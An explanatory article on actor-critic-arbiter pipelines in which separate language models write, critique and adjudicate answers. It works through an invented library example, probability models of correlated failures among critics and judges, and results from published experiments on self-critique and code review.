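# Actor-critic-arbiter pipelines for language model output

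## The three roles and how an answer passes through them

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Its answers usually read well, but some are wrong. One way to catch the errors is to have other models check the answers. In an actor-critic-arbiter pipeline, one model, the actor, writes an answer. A second, the critic, examines the answer against written standards and lists its objections. A third, the arbiter, decides which objections are valid, and the actor revises the answer to address them. The process can then repeat. *TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026) applies such a pipeline to technical documents, and *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) uses a similar one to check program code.

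The arrangement copies how authors, referees and editors work together. It is less clear that it works as well, because a referee and an author are two people with different educations, while the critic and actor may be the same model with different instructions. The recurring questions are therefore whether repeating the process reduces a single model's bias, and what happens when the critic and actor miss the same things.

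### What each role receives, produces and may not do

The actor receives the task, along with any source material, and writes a draft. It later gets the draft back with objections and revises it. It may argue against an objection, but it does not make the final decision.

The critic receives the task, the draft and the criteria, which are the written standards the answer has to meet (many papers call them a rubric). It produces flags, each of which is one specific objection. A flag is valid if the fault is real and invalid if it is not. The critic may not edit the answer, because it would then become a second actor whose text nobody has checked.

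*Critique-RL* (2025), a paper on training critics, uses a compact notation for the actor and critic roles. The actor turns a question x into an answer y. The critic takes the pair (x, y) and returns a critique c. The actor then uses (x, y, c) to write a refined answer y′. The critic has to judge whether y is right and also give advice that helps repair it. It can easily succeed at the first task and fail at the second, for example by correctly identifying a calculation error but proposing a repair that makes the calculation worse.

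The arbiter, which may be a model or a person, receives a flag, the actor's reply to it and the answer in dispute. It then upholds the flag, dismisses it or imposes a compromise, meaning a change other than the one the critic asked for. It also determines the final output, in the simplest version by deciding which changes the actor must make. The arbiter is not allowed to join the argument. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a strict version of this rule, in a system where models debate questions with no agreed answer, such as whether free will exists. The adjudicator may not produce arguments, hold a position of its own or see the persona assigned to each debater, such as an empiricist. These restrictions are meant to make the verdict depend on the arguments and not on who made them.

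A pipeline can omit the arbiter. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Ton and colleagues, 2025) uses only an actor and a critic. In each round after the first, the actor receives the task, its own last answer and the critic's feedback, then answers again. The experimenters score only its final answer. The feedback is advisory, so the actor can ignore a good comment or accept a bad one. An arbiter would make the decision instead, which helps only if it decides better than the actor would have.

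### One round, step by step

In generic form the procedure looks like this:

```
answer ← actor(task)
repeat for at most R rounds:
    flags, score ← critic(task, criteria, answer)
    if flags is empty, or score ≥ threshold:
        stop
    for each flag:
        reply   ← actor accepts or contests the flag, with a reason
        verdict ← arbiter(task, criteria, answer, flag, reply)
                  # uphold, dismiss or compromise
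    if the arbiter dismissed every flag:
        stop
    answer ← actor(task, answer, upheld flags, compromises)
return answer
```

If each role handles all the flags in a single model call, a full round takes four calls (criticism, reply, ruling and revision). Writing the initial draft takes one more, so R full rounds take 4R + 1 calls in total. A round in which the critic finds nothing takes only the criticism call.

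Giovannelli and Kent let a defender reply to a challenge by refuting it, conceding it or deferring. Real replies are less clear-cut, and a model can write at length without addressing the challenge. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) studies models that propose scientific hypotheses and models that attack them. It uses a separate judge to label each demand in a critique as answered, conceded, partial or dropped. The judge is instructed not to consider which side is scientifically right, only whether the reply addressed the demand, which is much easier to check.

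Designs also differ on which flags reach the arbiter. Giovannelli and Kent submit every challenge with its rebuttal. Zhou and colleagues submit only the suggestions that the actor has rejected. This saves calls, but when an actor wrongly accepts an invalid flag and damages a correct answer, the arbiter does not review the change.

The process usually stops when the list of flags is empty, a score passes a threshold, or the number of rounds reaches a cap, and a system can use several of these conditions together. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system that accepts a text only after a separate fact-checking model has found every claim supported and the critic's score has passed a threshold, typically 85. Qiu and Gill's system accepts the work at once if the first review finds no flaw, and it caps the exchange between its two reviewing models at five rounds.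 Zhou and colleagues run two rounds by default.

None of these conditions shows that the answer is right. An empty list means only that the critic found nothing. Whether an answer meets a threshold depends on how generously the critic scores. A cap can end the loop right after a revision, as in the pseudocode above, so that the last version goes out without a critic having checked it.

### An illustration

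The following example is invented. A parent asks: "My 12-year-old has lost her library card. Can she get a new one on Saturday, and what will it cost?" The actor and the critic both have the library's notice:

Saturday hours are 10.00 to 16.00. The front desk issues cards until 30 minutes before closing. A replacement card costs £3 but is free for members under 16. Members under 16 need a parent's signature on the form.

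There are two criteria. Every statement must agree with the notice (criterion 1), and the answer must include every condition that the reader has to meet (criterion 2). The actor's draft runs:

> Yes. The library is open on Saturday from 10.00 to 16.00, and the front desk issues cards until closing time. A replacement card is free for a 12-year-old.

The critic raises two flags, the actor replies to each, and the arbiter rules.

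| | Flag 1 (valid) | Flag 2 (invalid) |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "until closing time" | "free for a 12-year-old" |
| Criterion | 1 | 1 |
| Severity | Major | Critical |
| Evidence | "until 30 minutes before closing" | "A replacement card costs £3" |
| Proposed change | "until 15.30" | "costs £3" |
| Actor's reply | Accepts | Contests: the notice waives the charge under 16 |
| Arbiter's verdict | Uphold: closing is at 16.00, so the desk stops at 15.30 | Dismiss: the waiver covers a 12-year-old |

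The invalid flag has the higher severity and quotes the notice accurately, but the quotation stops half a sentence too early. Asking a critic for evidence makes a flag easier to check, but somebody still has to check it. If the actor had followed this flag without checking it, the parent would have gone to the library expecting to pay.

The actor now changes "closing time" to "15.30" and leaves the price alone. In the second round the critic raises no flags and the loop stops. The answer still lacks the parent's signature, which clearly breaches criterion 2. The actor left it out, the critic did not flag the omission, and the arbiter never considered it because it rules only on flags. This may be a shared blind spot, which is a kind of error that the actor makes and the critic or arbiter also misses. A single omission could equally be an accident, so it takes a repeated pattern to show a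 blind spot. Nothing in the log would distinguish this run from one that ended with a complete answer.

### Choices that change how the pipeline behaves

Pipelines that fit the same pseudocode can differ greatly, most obviously in which model fills each role. When the model that wrote the answer also criticises it, the result is self-critique, even if the critic runs in a fresh conversation under its own instructions. The fresh conversation hides the actor's working from the critic but does not change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it writes. Zhou and colleagues use a different model for the actor and each of two critics. Estornell and colleagues train the actor and critic separately, so even two copies of one model end up with different weights.

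The roles also differ in what they can see. Waites splits criticism between two models: the Corroborator, which compares the draft with the source documents, and the Critic, which judges whether the argument is complete and clear without access to the sources. The Critic lacks the software function that retrieves source documents, so no instruction can make it consult them. Waites reasons that a reader who knows the evidence exists will tend to pass a claim that the text itself leaves unsupported. Because the Critic cannot detect fabrication, the Corroborator works first and sends unsupported drafts back. In the library example, a critic that couldn't see the notice could not have raised either flag on those grounds.

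Arbiters may need restrictions of the same kind. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes instructions for a judge of ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge must decide separately whether the proposed grid is correct and whether the critic's official stance, agree or disagree, is correct. If the speeches conflict with the grids, the judge must go by the grids. Confidence, rhetoric and concessions do not count as evidence, and one verified mismatch is enough to reject the proposed grid. These rules require the arbiter to check the answer itself, which it cannot do if it receives only a flag and a reply and has to go by which sounds better.

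An arbiter's power can also be narrow, limited to selecting an answer, or wide. *From Retrieval to Reasoning* (2026) describes a narrow case, a system that predicts from microscope images how a chemical compound acts on cells. The arbiter picks from a list of candidate mechanisms that earlier steps assembled. It is not allowed to call tools or gather new evidence, and ordinary code then checks whether its choice is eligible. If the choice fails, the system uses the best eligible candidate, and if no known mechanism has adequate support, it returns "novel".

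Giovannelli and Kent's adjudicator rules. It scores challenger and defender from 0 to 1 on logic and on ethics, and combines the two scores with weights that add up to 1. Call the results c for the challenger and d for the defender, and let τ be a margin that the user sets:

- if c − d ≥ τ, the criticism stands;
- if d − c ≥ τ, the rebuttal stands;
- otherwise the matter is unresolved.

With τ at 0.1, scores of 0.70 and 0.65 leave a dispute unresolved because they differ by only 0.05, and the pipeline records the dispute as an uncertainty. A defender that loses must weaken some part of its position, and one that wins may strengthen it. A wider margin produces fewer wrong rulings but leaves more disputes unresolved, and a designer who needs one final text has to decide how to handle them.

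In the broadest version of the role, the arbiter rewrites the answer itself. It can then correct a fault even when the critic proposed a bad fix. But the rewrite is a new draft, which goes unreviewed unless another round follows.

A second round lets the critic examine the revision, which may contain faults that the draft did not, but it also gives the critic another chance to raise invalid flags. Zhou and colleagues give the actor a memory of suggestions rejected in earlier rounds so that old disputes do not start again. This is sensible when the rejections were right, but it can help make a wrong rejection permanent.

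### The borrowed name

"Actor" and "critic" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The actor there chooses actions. The critic learns to estimate V(s), the total future reward to expect from a situation s, with distant rewards counting for less. After an action that brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the critic's estimates give an error signal:

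δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. If δ is positive, the result was better than the critic had predicted, and the actor becomes more likely to choose that action again. The critic also uses δ to correct its own estimate. A well-known 1983 system learned this way to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only outside signal was failure, when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track, and the critic turned that rare signal into useful feedback at every step.

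Very little of this carries over to the language model pipeline. The critic usually comments on a finished text and trains nothing, so the actor's weights stay the same however many rounds are run. Among the exceptions, Estornell and colleagues train both of their models, using an estimate of how likely a conversation is to end in the right answer from any given point. That estimate is close to the V(s) of reinforcement learning, but it comes from simulating a further round several times, not from the model they call the critic, which writes feedback.

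The three-part name has no settled use either. MARS, a system that Qiu and Gill use for comparison, has an author, three reviewers and a meta-reviewer. Other works have their own words:

| Work | Writes the answer | Objects | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Generator | Reviewer | Judge |
| Giovannelli and Kent | Defender | Challenger | Adjudicator |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Proposer | Critic | Judge |
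| Waites | Composer | Corroborator, Critic | No separate role |

Familiar role names can also mislead, because systems use them differently. In Qiu and Gill's system, the reviewer examines the code and the "critic" examines the review. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) is a proposal for knowledge bases that models maintain jointly. Its "arbiter" steps in when a vote is inconclusive and rules on whether the deliberation was fair, while the reviewers judge the quality of the content.

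*Are Language Models Up to Sequential Optimization Problems?* (Abbasloo, 2025) proposes ACE (Act, Critique, Evolve), which is modeled on Hegel's thesis, antithesis and synthesis. Its terms come closest to actor, critic and arbiter, but it has no independent arbiter. An Actor proposes a strategy, a Critic objects to it, and a Synthesizer merges the two. In the prompt template, the Synthesizer is the previous round's Actor, continuing its own conversation with the Critic's comments added, so the Actor judges objections to its own work. One underlying model fills every role, so the criticism is also self-critique.

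ACE still did well on the problem Abbasloo built it for. The task was to find the highest point of an unknown landscape with a limited number of measurements, and coming within 5 per cent of the maximum counted as success. Over 100 trials on simple landscapes, GPT-4-32K succeeded 36 per cent of the time alone and 88 per cent with ACE. Debate between copies of the model reached 39 per cent and self-reflection 30 per cent. The gain was much smaller with Llama-3-70B, a weaker model, which went from 16 to 29 per cent with ACE and reached 27 per cent with majority voting. On harder landscapes, GPT-4-32K only went from 4 to 9 per cent with ACE.

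Unlike many critics, ACE's critic received the measured heights along with the strategy. The measurements provided an external check, a test of the answer that does not depend on a model's opinion. Abbasloo also tried a version without such feedback on multiple-choice examination questions. It scored 88.4 against the unaided model's 87.1 on a random set, 85.0 against 80.2 on college physics, and slightly below the unaided model on high-school statistics. He concludes that the feedback is essential to good criticism. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the tasks changed along with the feedback and the rival methods on the landscape task also received the measurements.

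### Bias and random error

A language model samples its words from the probabilities it has learned, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Averaging over repeated answers reduces this random error. It does not remove single-model bias, which is a systematic error or preference of one model. Suppose a model estimates some quantity, and each estimate equals the truth plus a constant bias b plus a random error with variance σ². The average of n independent estimates has a random error with variance σ²/n, so averaging a hundred estimates shrinks the typical random error to a tenth of its size but leaves b unchanged.

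For questions with two possible answers, taking a majority vote over repeated samples can make a model less accurate. If the model picks the right answer 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote over 25 independent samples is right about 98 per cent of the time. If it picks the right answer only 30 per cent of the time, the same vote is right about 2 per cent of the time, because voting removes the randomness but leaves the bias. The samples then mostly agree on the wrong answer, which an observer could easily mistake for a sign that it is right.

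The same holds for critics. Suppose a critic flags the missing signature in the library example in 40 per cent of runs. The probability that at least one of three independent runs will flag it is then 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. But if the critic always treats signatures as too minor to mention, even a hundred runs will miss the omission.

Criticism is more than resampling, though, because a model instructed to find fault with an answer may reveal errors that a model instructed to write one never would. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens when both have the same weights. In Qiu and Gill's test on 105 programming tasks, adding a second independent reviewer from the same model did not help. The share of tasks solved was 77 per cent with one reviewer and 75 per cent with two. Shared bias would produce this result, but the difference is about two tasks, and a test of that size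 could also have missed a small real gain.

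## What probability theory says about critics, arbiters and shared errors

A round of criticism corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Accuracy rises if it corrects more answers than it spoils, and a few rates determine both numbers.

### One round of criticism

Suppose an actor answers N questions and gets a share p of them right. The critic flags a share c of the wrong answers (the catch rate) and a share f of the right ones (the false alarm rate). The arbiter upholds a share u of the valid flags and a share w of the invalid ones. After an upheld valid flag, the actor reaches the right answer with probability r, the repair rate. After an upheld invalid flag, it turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability s, the spoiling rate. Then:

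- answers gained = N(1 − p) × c × u × r
- answers lost = Np × f × w × s

This scheme treats each answer as right or wrong, allows at most one flag per answer, and counts every flag on a wrong answer as valid. Real critics sometimes object to a wrong answer for a bad reason, which the scheme represents as a lower repair rate.

Suppose the actor first gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. The catch rate is 60 per cent, the false alarm rate 10 per cent, the repair rate 50 per cent and the spoiling rate 30 per cent. Without an arbiter, the actor follows every flag, so u and w are both 1. The round repairs 200 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 60 answers and spoils 800 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 24, which leaves 836 right.

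Now suppose that the critic shares a blind spot with the actor, which cuts the catch rate to 20 per cent. The round repairs only 20 answers but still spoils 24, because false alarms come from the right answers, which have not changed. That leaves 796 right answers, slightly fewer than with no criticism. At these rates, the critic has to catch at least 24 per cent of the errors to avoid reducing the number of right answers.

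The blind spot also changes what the arbiter receives. At a catch rate of 60 per cent the critic raises 120 valid flags and 80 invalid ones. At 20 per cent it raises 40 valid flags and the same 80 invalid ones, so two flags in three are wrong. An arbiter that upholds 90 per cent of the valid flags and 30 per cent of the invalid ones gives these results:

| Catch rate | Arbiter | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after the round |
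|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 60 | 24 | 836 |
| 60% | Yes | 54 | 7 | 847 |
| 20% | No | 20 | 24 | 796 |
| 20% | Yes | 18 | 7 | 811 |

The arbiter adds about 11 correct answers when the critic works well and about 15 when the critic has the blind spot, all by preventing damage. The 160 wrong answers that a critic with the blind spot fails to flag never reach the arbiter.

An arbiter can also be too strict. At the higher catch rate, one that dismisses 90 per cent of the invalid flags but also 40 per cent of the valid ones leaves 834 answers right, two fewer than with no arbiter. An arbiter may also share the actor's blind spot. If the critic catches 60 per cent of errors but the arbiter upholds only 30 per cent of the valid flags, the round repairs 18 answers, as many as with the weaker critic and the better arbiter. The formula multiplies the two rates, so swapping them between critic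 and arbiter doesn't change the number of repairs.

The actor's accuracy matters too. If the same critic, with no arbiter, reviews an actor that gets 950 of the 1,000 questions right, the round repairs 15 of the 50 errors but spoils about 28 right answers, leaving about 936 right. A critic that helped a weaker actor can therefore harm a more accurate one, even though the critic is no worse.

### Repeating the round

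Let a be the probability that one round repairs a wrong answer (c × u × r) and b the probability that it spoils a right one (f × w × s). If both stay the same from round to round, each answer moves between two states, right and wrong, and the share of right answers after round t + 1 is

p(t+1) = (1 − b) p(t) + a (1 − p(t))

Accuracy stops changing when the repairs equal the spoiled answers, that is, when a(1 − p) = bp. Solving for p gives the limit

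p* = a / (a + b)

and each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by 1 − a − b. Without an arbiter, the critic that catches 60 per cent of errors has a = 0.30 and b = 0.03, which gives a limit of 0.909. At a catch rate of 20 per cent a falls to 0.10 and the limit to 0.769, which is below the starting accuracy of 0.80.

| Catch rate | Arbiter | a | b | 1 round | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | Limit |
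|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.907 | 0.909 |
| 60% | Yes | 0.27 | 0.009 | 0.847 | 0.905 | 0.961 | 0.968 |
| 20% | No | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.769 |
| 20% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.871 | 0.909 |

As rounds repeat, accuracy approaches a limit that depends only on how often the pipeline repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils correct ones, whatever the actor's starting accuracy. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.03, the limit is 0.909, so accuracy rises if it starts at 0.50 and falls if it starts at 0.95.

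*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same recursion for a model that revises its own answers. It uses two rates from their earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). The Confidence Level (CL) is the probability that a right answer stays right, which is 1 − b. The Critique Score (CS) is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right, which is a. The recursion's limit is CS / (1 − CL + CS), which equals a / (a + b).

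Yang and colleagues estimated the two rates from a single round of self-correction and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. To make a model revise, they asked it the question again. Over five rounds, the predicted curves lay close to the measured ones for the combinations they tested of eight models and eight datasets. They also gave Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model, sets of first answers with accuracies from 0 to 100 per cent, and its final accuracy was the same each time. When they added "Are you sure?" to the prompt on school mathematics problems, accuracy fell each round towards a limit below its starting point, so the limit they call an upper bound was a lower bound in that case.

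They conclude that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning revision without outside feedback. That claim is too broad for the evidence, because each limit applies to one model with one prompt, and the models they tested are now old. They also left revision with external feedback for later work, so the experiments do not cover a separate critic. The arithmetic still applies to a pipeline as long as its assumptions hold.

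The most doubtful assumption is that every wrong answer has an independent chance of being corrected in each round. A critic that misses an error in round one because of a blind spot will probably miss it again in round two. Suppose the actor always gets 10 per cent of the questions wrong and the critic never objects to those answers. Accuracy on the other 90 per cent still settles at 0.909, so overall accuracy tends to 0.9 × 0.909 = 0.818. From a start of 0.80, unlimited repetition gains less than two percentage points. Even a perfect arbiter, which never let a right answer be replaced by a wrong one, could not raise accuracy above 0.90.

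A single measured round does not reveal this. Suppose that 100 of the 200 wrong answers are uncatchable and that a round repairs each of the others with probability 0.6. The average repair probability is still 0.30, and the first round still ends with 836 correct answers. The simple chain then predicts a limit of 0.909, but the true limit is 0.857 because the early rounds use up the errors that are easy to find. Yang and colleagues first derive the recursion for a single question, with its own rates, and then assume that the averages over a whole dataset stay constant. They checked this assumption on Llama3-8B-Instruct, where the averages barely moved. Anyone running a pipeline would have to check it again, preferably over several rounds.

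The chain model also fails when a pipeline has memory. Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer, so earlier rounds could not affect the next one. Zhou and colleagues' pipeline stores rejected suggestions, so the critic's effect changes from round to round.

The stopping rule also affects final accuracy. If the loop ends as soon as the critic raises no flag, an error that the critic misses once is never corrected. With a catch rate of 60 per cent and no arbiter, this rule gives a final accuracy of 0.869, compared with 0.909 for endless repetition. With a catch rate of 20 per cent, it gives 0.799, which is better than the 0.769 for endless repetition because most right answers leave the loop before a later round can make them wrong. Under this rule, the starting accuracy does affect the result.

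### Why separately built systems fail together

The catch rate used so far was chosen for the example. A designer might try to predict it from each model's own error rate. Multiplying the two error rates gives the share of items on which both models fail only if their errors are independent. If the actor and a critic from another company are each wrong on 20 per cent of items, that share would be 4 per cent. Software engineers made the same calculation in the 1980s about N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the results.

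Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the multiplication fails even if the teams never communicate. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program, picked at random from all those that teams might write, fails on input x. It measures how difficult the input is. For one particular input, two separately written programs fail together with probability θ(x)². For an input X drawn at random, the probability is the average of that square:

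P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))

E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies between them. The first term on the right is the naive product. Because the variance cannot be negative, assuming independence makes the system look safer than it is unless every input is equally difficult.

The reason is that if one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Eckhardt and Lee compare this with tossing two coins together under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under the other. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26 per cent of trials rather than 25, even though neither coin affects the other.

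The difference is tiny with two coins but can be enormous when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) shows this with an invented example. No program fails on an input that makes up 99 per cent of use, and difficulty on four rare inputs ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A single program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034 per cent of inputs, but the correct figure is 0.37 per cent, about 110 times as high.

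For an actor and a critic, let θ(x) be the probability that a model goes wrong on item x, whether it is writing the answer or checking it. Suppose that both are certain to fail on 10 per cent of items and fail with probability 1/9, or 11.1 per cent, on each of the rest. Each is then wrong on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 20 per cent of items. They fail together on

0.1 × 1² + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 0.111

which is 11.1 per cent of items and not 4. The actor makes 200 errors in 1,000 items and the critic misses 111 of them. Its catch rate is therefore about 44 per cent, where independence would have implied 80.

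Adding more critics of the same kind hardly helps. A second one reduces the number of errors that every critic misses from 111 to about 101, and a third reduces it to just over 100. The remaining 100 are errors that this kind of critic is certain to miss. Running the same critic again has the same effect. If the actor repairs everything the critic catches in the first round, 111 errors remain, including the 100 that the critic cannot catch. The catch rate therefore drops from 44 per cent in the first round to about 9 per cent in the second, although the critic has not changed. In this way, a repair probability that seems constant can fall sharply over successive rounds.

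*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the difficulty model to programs that improve through debugging, and examines whether they become less diverse as each becomes more reliable.

Eckhardt and Lee show that as the number of voters grows, the majority vote on each input comes to match how more than half of the population does on it, right or wrong. In the example above, an unlimited panel would still be wrong on 10 per cent of items. If 60 per cent of the population fails on some group of inputs, adding voters makes the result on that group steadily worse. If no more than half of the population fails on any input, voting does help on average, but usually by less than independence implies. For one plausible distribution of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that seventeen programs would be needed to bring failures below one in a billion, compared with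 five under the independence formula. They had no data to estimate that distribution, so the figures are only an illustration.

Language models have since produced the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI systems write 48 versions of a missile-defence program that people had written for a well-known 1986 experiment. In a million tests, two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. Many versions made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them.

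Voting in threes still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, much of that gain came from outvoting one version that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single versions would have been about 173. The worst trio failed 419 times. Ron and colleagues trace some other failures to an ambiguity in the specification. Unclear criteria could similarly cause errors in both a critic and an arbiter, since both have to interpret the same wording.

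### Critics that find different things hard

The calculation changes if the critic has a different pattern of difficulty. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let two programs come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The probability of joint failure becomes

P(both fail) = E[θA(X)] × E[θB(X)] + Cov(θA(X), θB(X))

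The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In a pipeline, anything that changes the probability of failure on particular items, such as different weights, instructions or evidence, could count as a different method. Waites gives one checker the sources and withholds them from another, which is an example of what this literature calls forced diversity. Two calls to one model with the same instructions and evidence have the same difficulty function, even if each call starts a fresh conversation.

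Go back to the actor that always fails on a tenth of items and fails on one in nine of the others. Give it a critic that is equally accurate overall, and vary only how far the critic's hard tenth overlaps with the actor's:

| Overlap of the two hard tenths | Joint failure | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11.1% | 44% |
| Half | 7.2% | 64% |
| None | 3.2% | 84% |

Without overlap, the pair does better than independence would predict. Littlewood and Miller proved that this is possible, but Littlewood and colleagues doubt that it has much practical use, because nobody could justify assuming it for a real system. The 1986 experiment showed a positive correlation, and the one negative correlation they report came from a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. They still think it reasonable to expect some difference between any two methods. If so, with individual reliability held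 equal, a mixed pair should do at least somewhat better than the Eckhardt and Lee model predicts.

Critics are seldom equally reliable, and an independent critic can be worse than a dependent one. Suppose a weak model's errors are unrelated to the actor's, but it catches only 40 per cent of faults of every kind. A copy of the actor catches more, at 44 per cent. The weak model may still be worth adding as a second critic, because it catches 40 per cent of the errors on the hard items, where the copy catches none.

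Some systems fail only when every version fails, such as a panel of critics in which any one can raise the alarm. Littlewood and Miller found that such systems do best when the versions are spread evenly over the available methods, provided the methods are otherwise equally good. With five critics from three model families, a 2-2-1 split is therefore better than 3-1-1. This result covers only missed errors. Each extra critic also adds false alarms, which a protection system that can safely shut down may tolerate better than a pipeline that rewrites text. Littlewood and Miller found no such simple rule for two-out-of-three voting, and Littlewood and colleagues note that three versions from a mix of methods can even be less reliable than three from one method.

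These results are all averages over inputs and over the programs a method might produce. They can guide a choice between designs, but finding a particular critic's catch rate requires testing it on errors the actor actually makes.

### How many judges a panel is worth

A panel of judges or arbiters raises the same problem of shared errors, and one number can summarise how serious it is. Suppose k judges each give an estimate with variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average is

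(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

An average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A panel of k judges is equivalent to k independent judges when the correlation ρ is 0, and to a single judge when ρ is 1. As k grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 a panel of any size is equivalent to at most two.

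In the difficulty model, two judges are each wrong on 20 per cent of items and both wrong on 11.1 per cent, so the correlation between their errors, ρ, is (0.111 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.44. Nine judges with this correlation are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more judges cannot raise that number above 2.25. These figures are invented, but Kohli (2026) measured a similar effect in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where nine language models with an average error correlation of 0.39 carried as much information as 2.18 independent judges.

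The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are equally correlated, but an average correlation can hide groups. Suppose four of five judges are copies that always agree, and the fifth is independent of them. Six of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and four have 0, so the average is 0.6 and the formula gives 1.5 judges. Removing three of the copies would leave two independent judges, which is a better panel at less than half the cost. Kohli tested for this with a calculation that does not assume equal correlations. It gave 2.16, so uneven grouping did not distort the estimate much for those nine models.

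The effective number describes how much an average varies, and it does not translate directly into the accuracy of a vote. In the running example, a majority of nine judges is wrong on 10.1 per cent of items, while a majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error rate would be wrong on about 2 per cent. ρ also does not explain why the judges fail together. In Kohli's analysis, item difficulty, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, accounted for only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, and 13.5 per cent when the items were sorted more finely. Models may find quite different items difficult than people do, in which case people's sense of which questions are hard is a poor guide to where a panel of models will fail.

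Correlation also weakens agreement as evidence. Suppose two judges in the running example give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 5.9 per cent of such cases. With the shared difficulty, the figure is 13.5 per cent, not far below one judge's error rate of 20 per cent. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that when two judges disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows the answer. Agreement offers no such proof that the judges are right. A pipeline that sends only disputed points to a person will therefore never send the errors that all its models share.

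## Experiments comparing separate critics with self-critique

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan and colleagues had one model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, and reported gains from this self-critique. But in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models did not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. *AhaPro* (2026) describes later work that narrowed the problem. Tyen and colleagues (2024) got better corrections by telling a model where its error was, and Kumar and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to correct itself. Developers also began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and often check their own work without being asked, so a separate critic now has to find errors that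 this checking missed.

### Adversarial Review on programming tasks

Qiu and Gill built their system, Adversarial Review, one step at a time on the 105 programming tasks mentioned earlier. These come from LiveCodeBench, which grades programs with hidden tests. Every method used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, so differences between the methods' results cannot come from using different models.

In zero-shot, the simplest method, the model writes the program once. In Self-Refine, it then criticises and rewrites its own code. In the next two methods, one or two separate reviewers criticise the code, and the actor then edits it once. MARS uses three independent reviewers and a fourth call that merges their reviews. In Adversarial Review, a single reviewer flags bugs, and a "critic", better called an auditor, checks the review for false alarms and missed bugs. The reviewer and auditor exchange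 comments until they agree before the actor edits the code.

| Method | Tasks solved (of 105) | Share | Hard tasks solved (of 57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 81 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-Refine | 81 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 81 | 77% | 36 |
| Two reviewers | 79 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 86 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 91 | 87% | 43 |

The paper gives only percentages for the full set, but each matches exactly one whole number of tasks. The MARS figures here come from the paper's table, while its text gives 85 per cent and 43 hard tasks. The table is probably right, because the text also puts MARS 5 points above the simpler methods and 3 hard tasks above the single reviewer, and those margins match the table's 82 per cent and 39 hard tasks.

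Adversarial Review solved ten more tasks than zero-shot and five more than MARS. Whether the ten-task lead could be luck depends on how many results changed in each direction, which Qiu and Gill do not report. If the two methods were equally good, a split as uneven as ten tasks gained and none lost would occur by chance about once in 500 comparisons, but one as uneven as 17 gained and 7 lost would occur about once in 16. The evidence for the lead over MARS is weaker, because even the most favourable split, five gained and none lost, would occur by chance once in 16 comparisons. Qiu and Gill also designed the system on these same tasks, adding each step in response to the previous results, which tends to inflate the final version's score.

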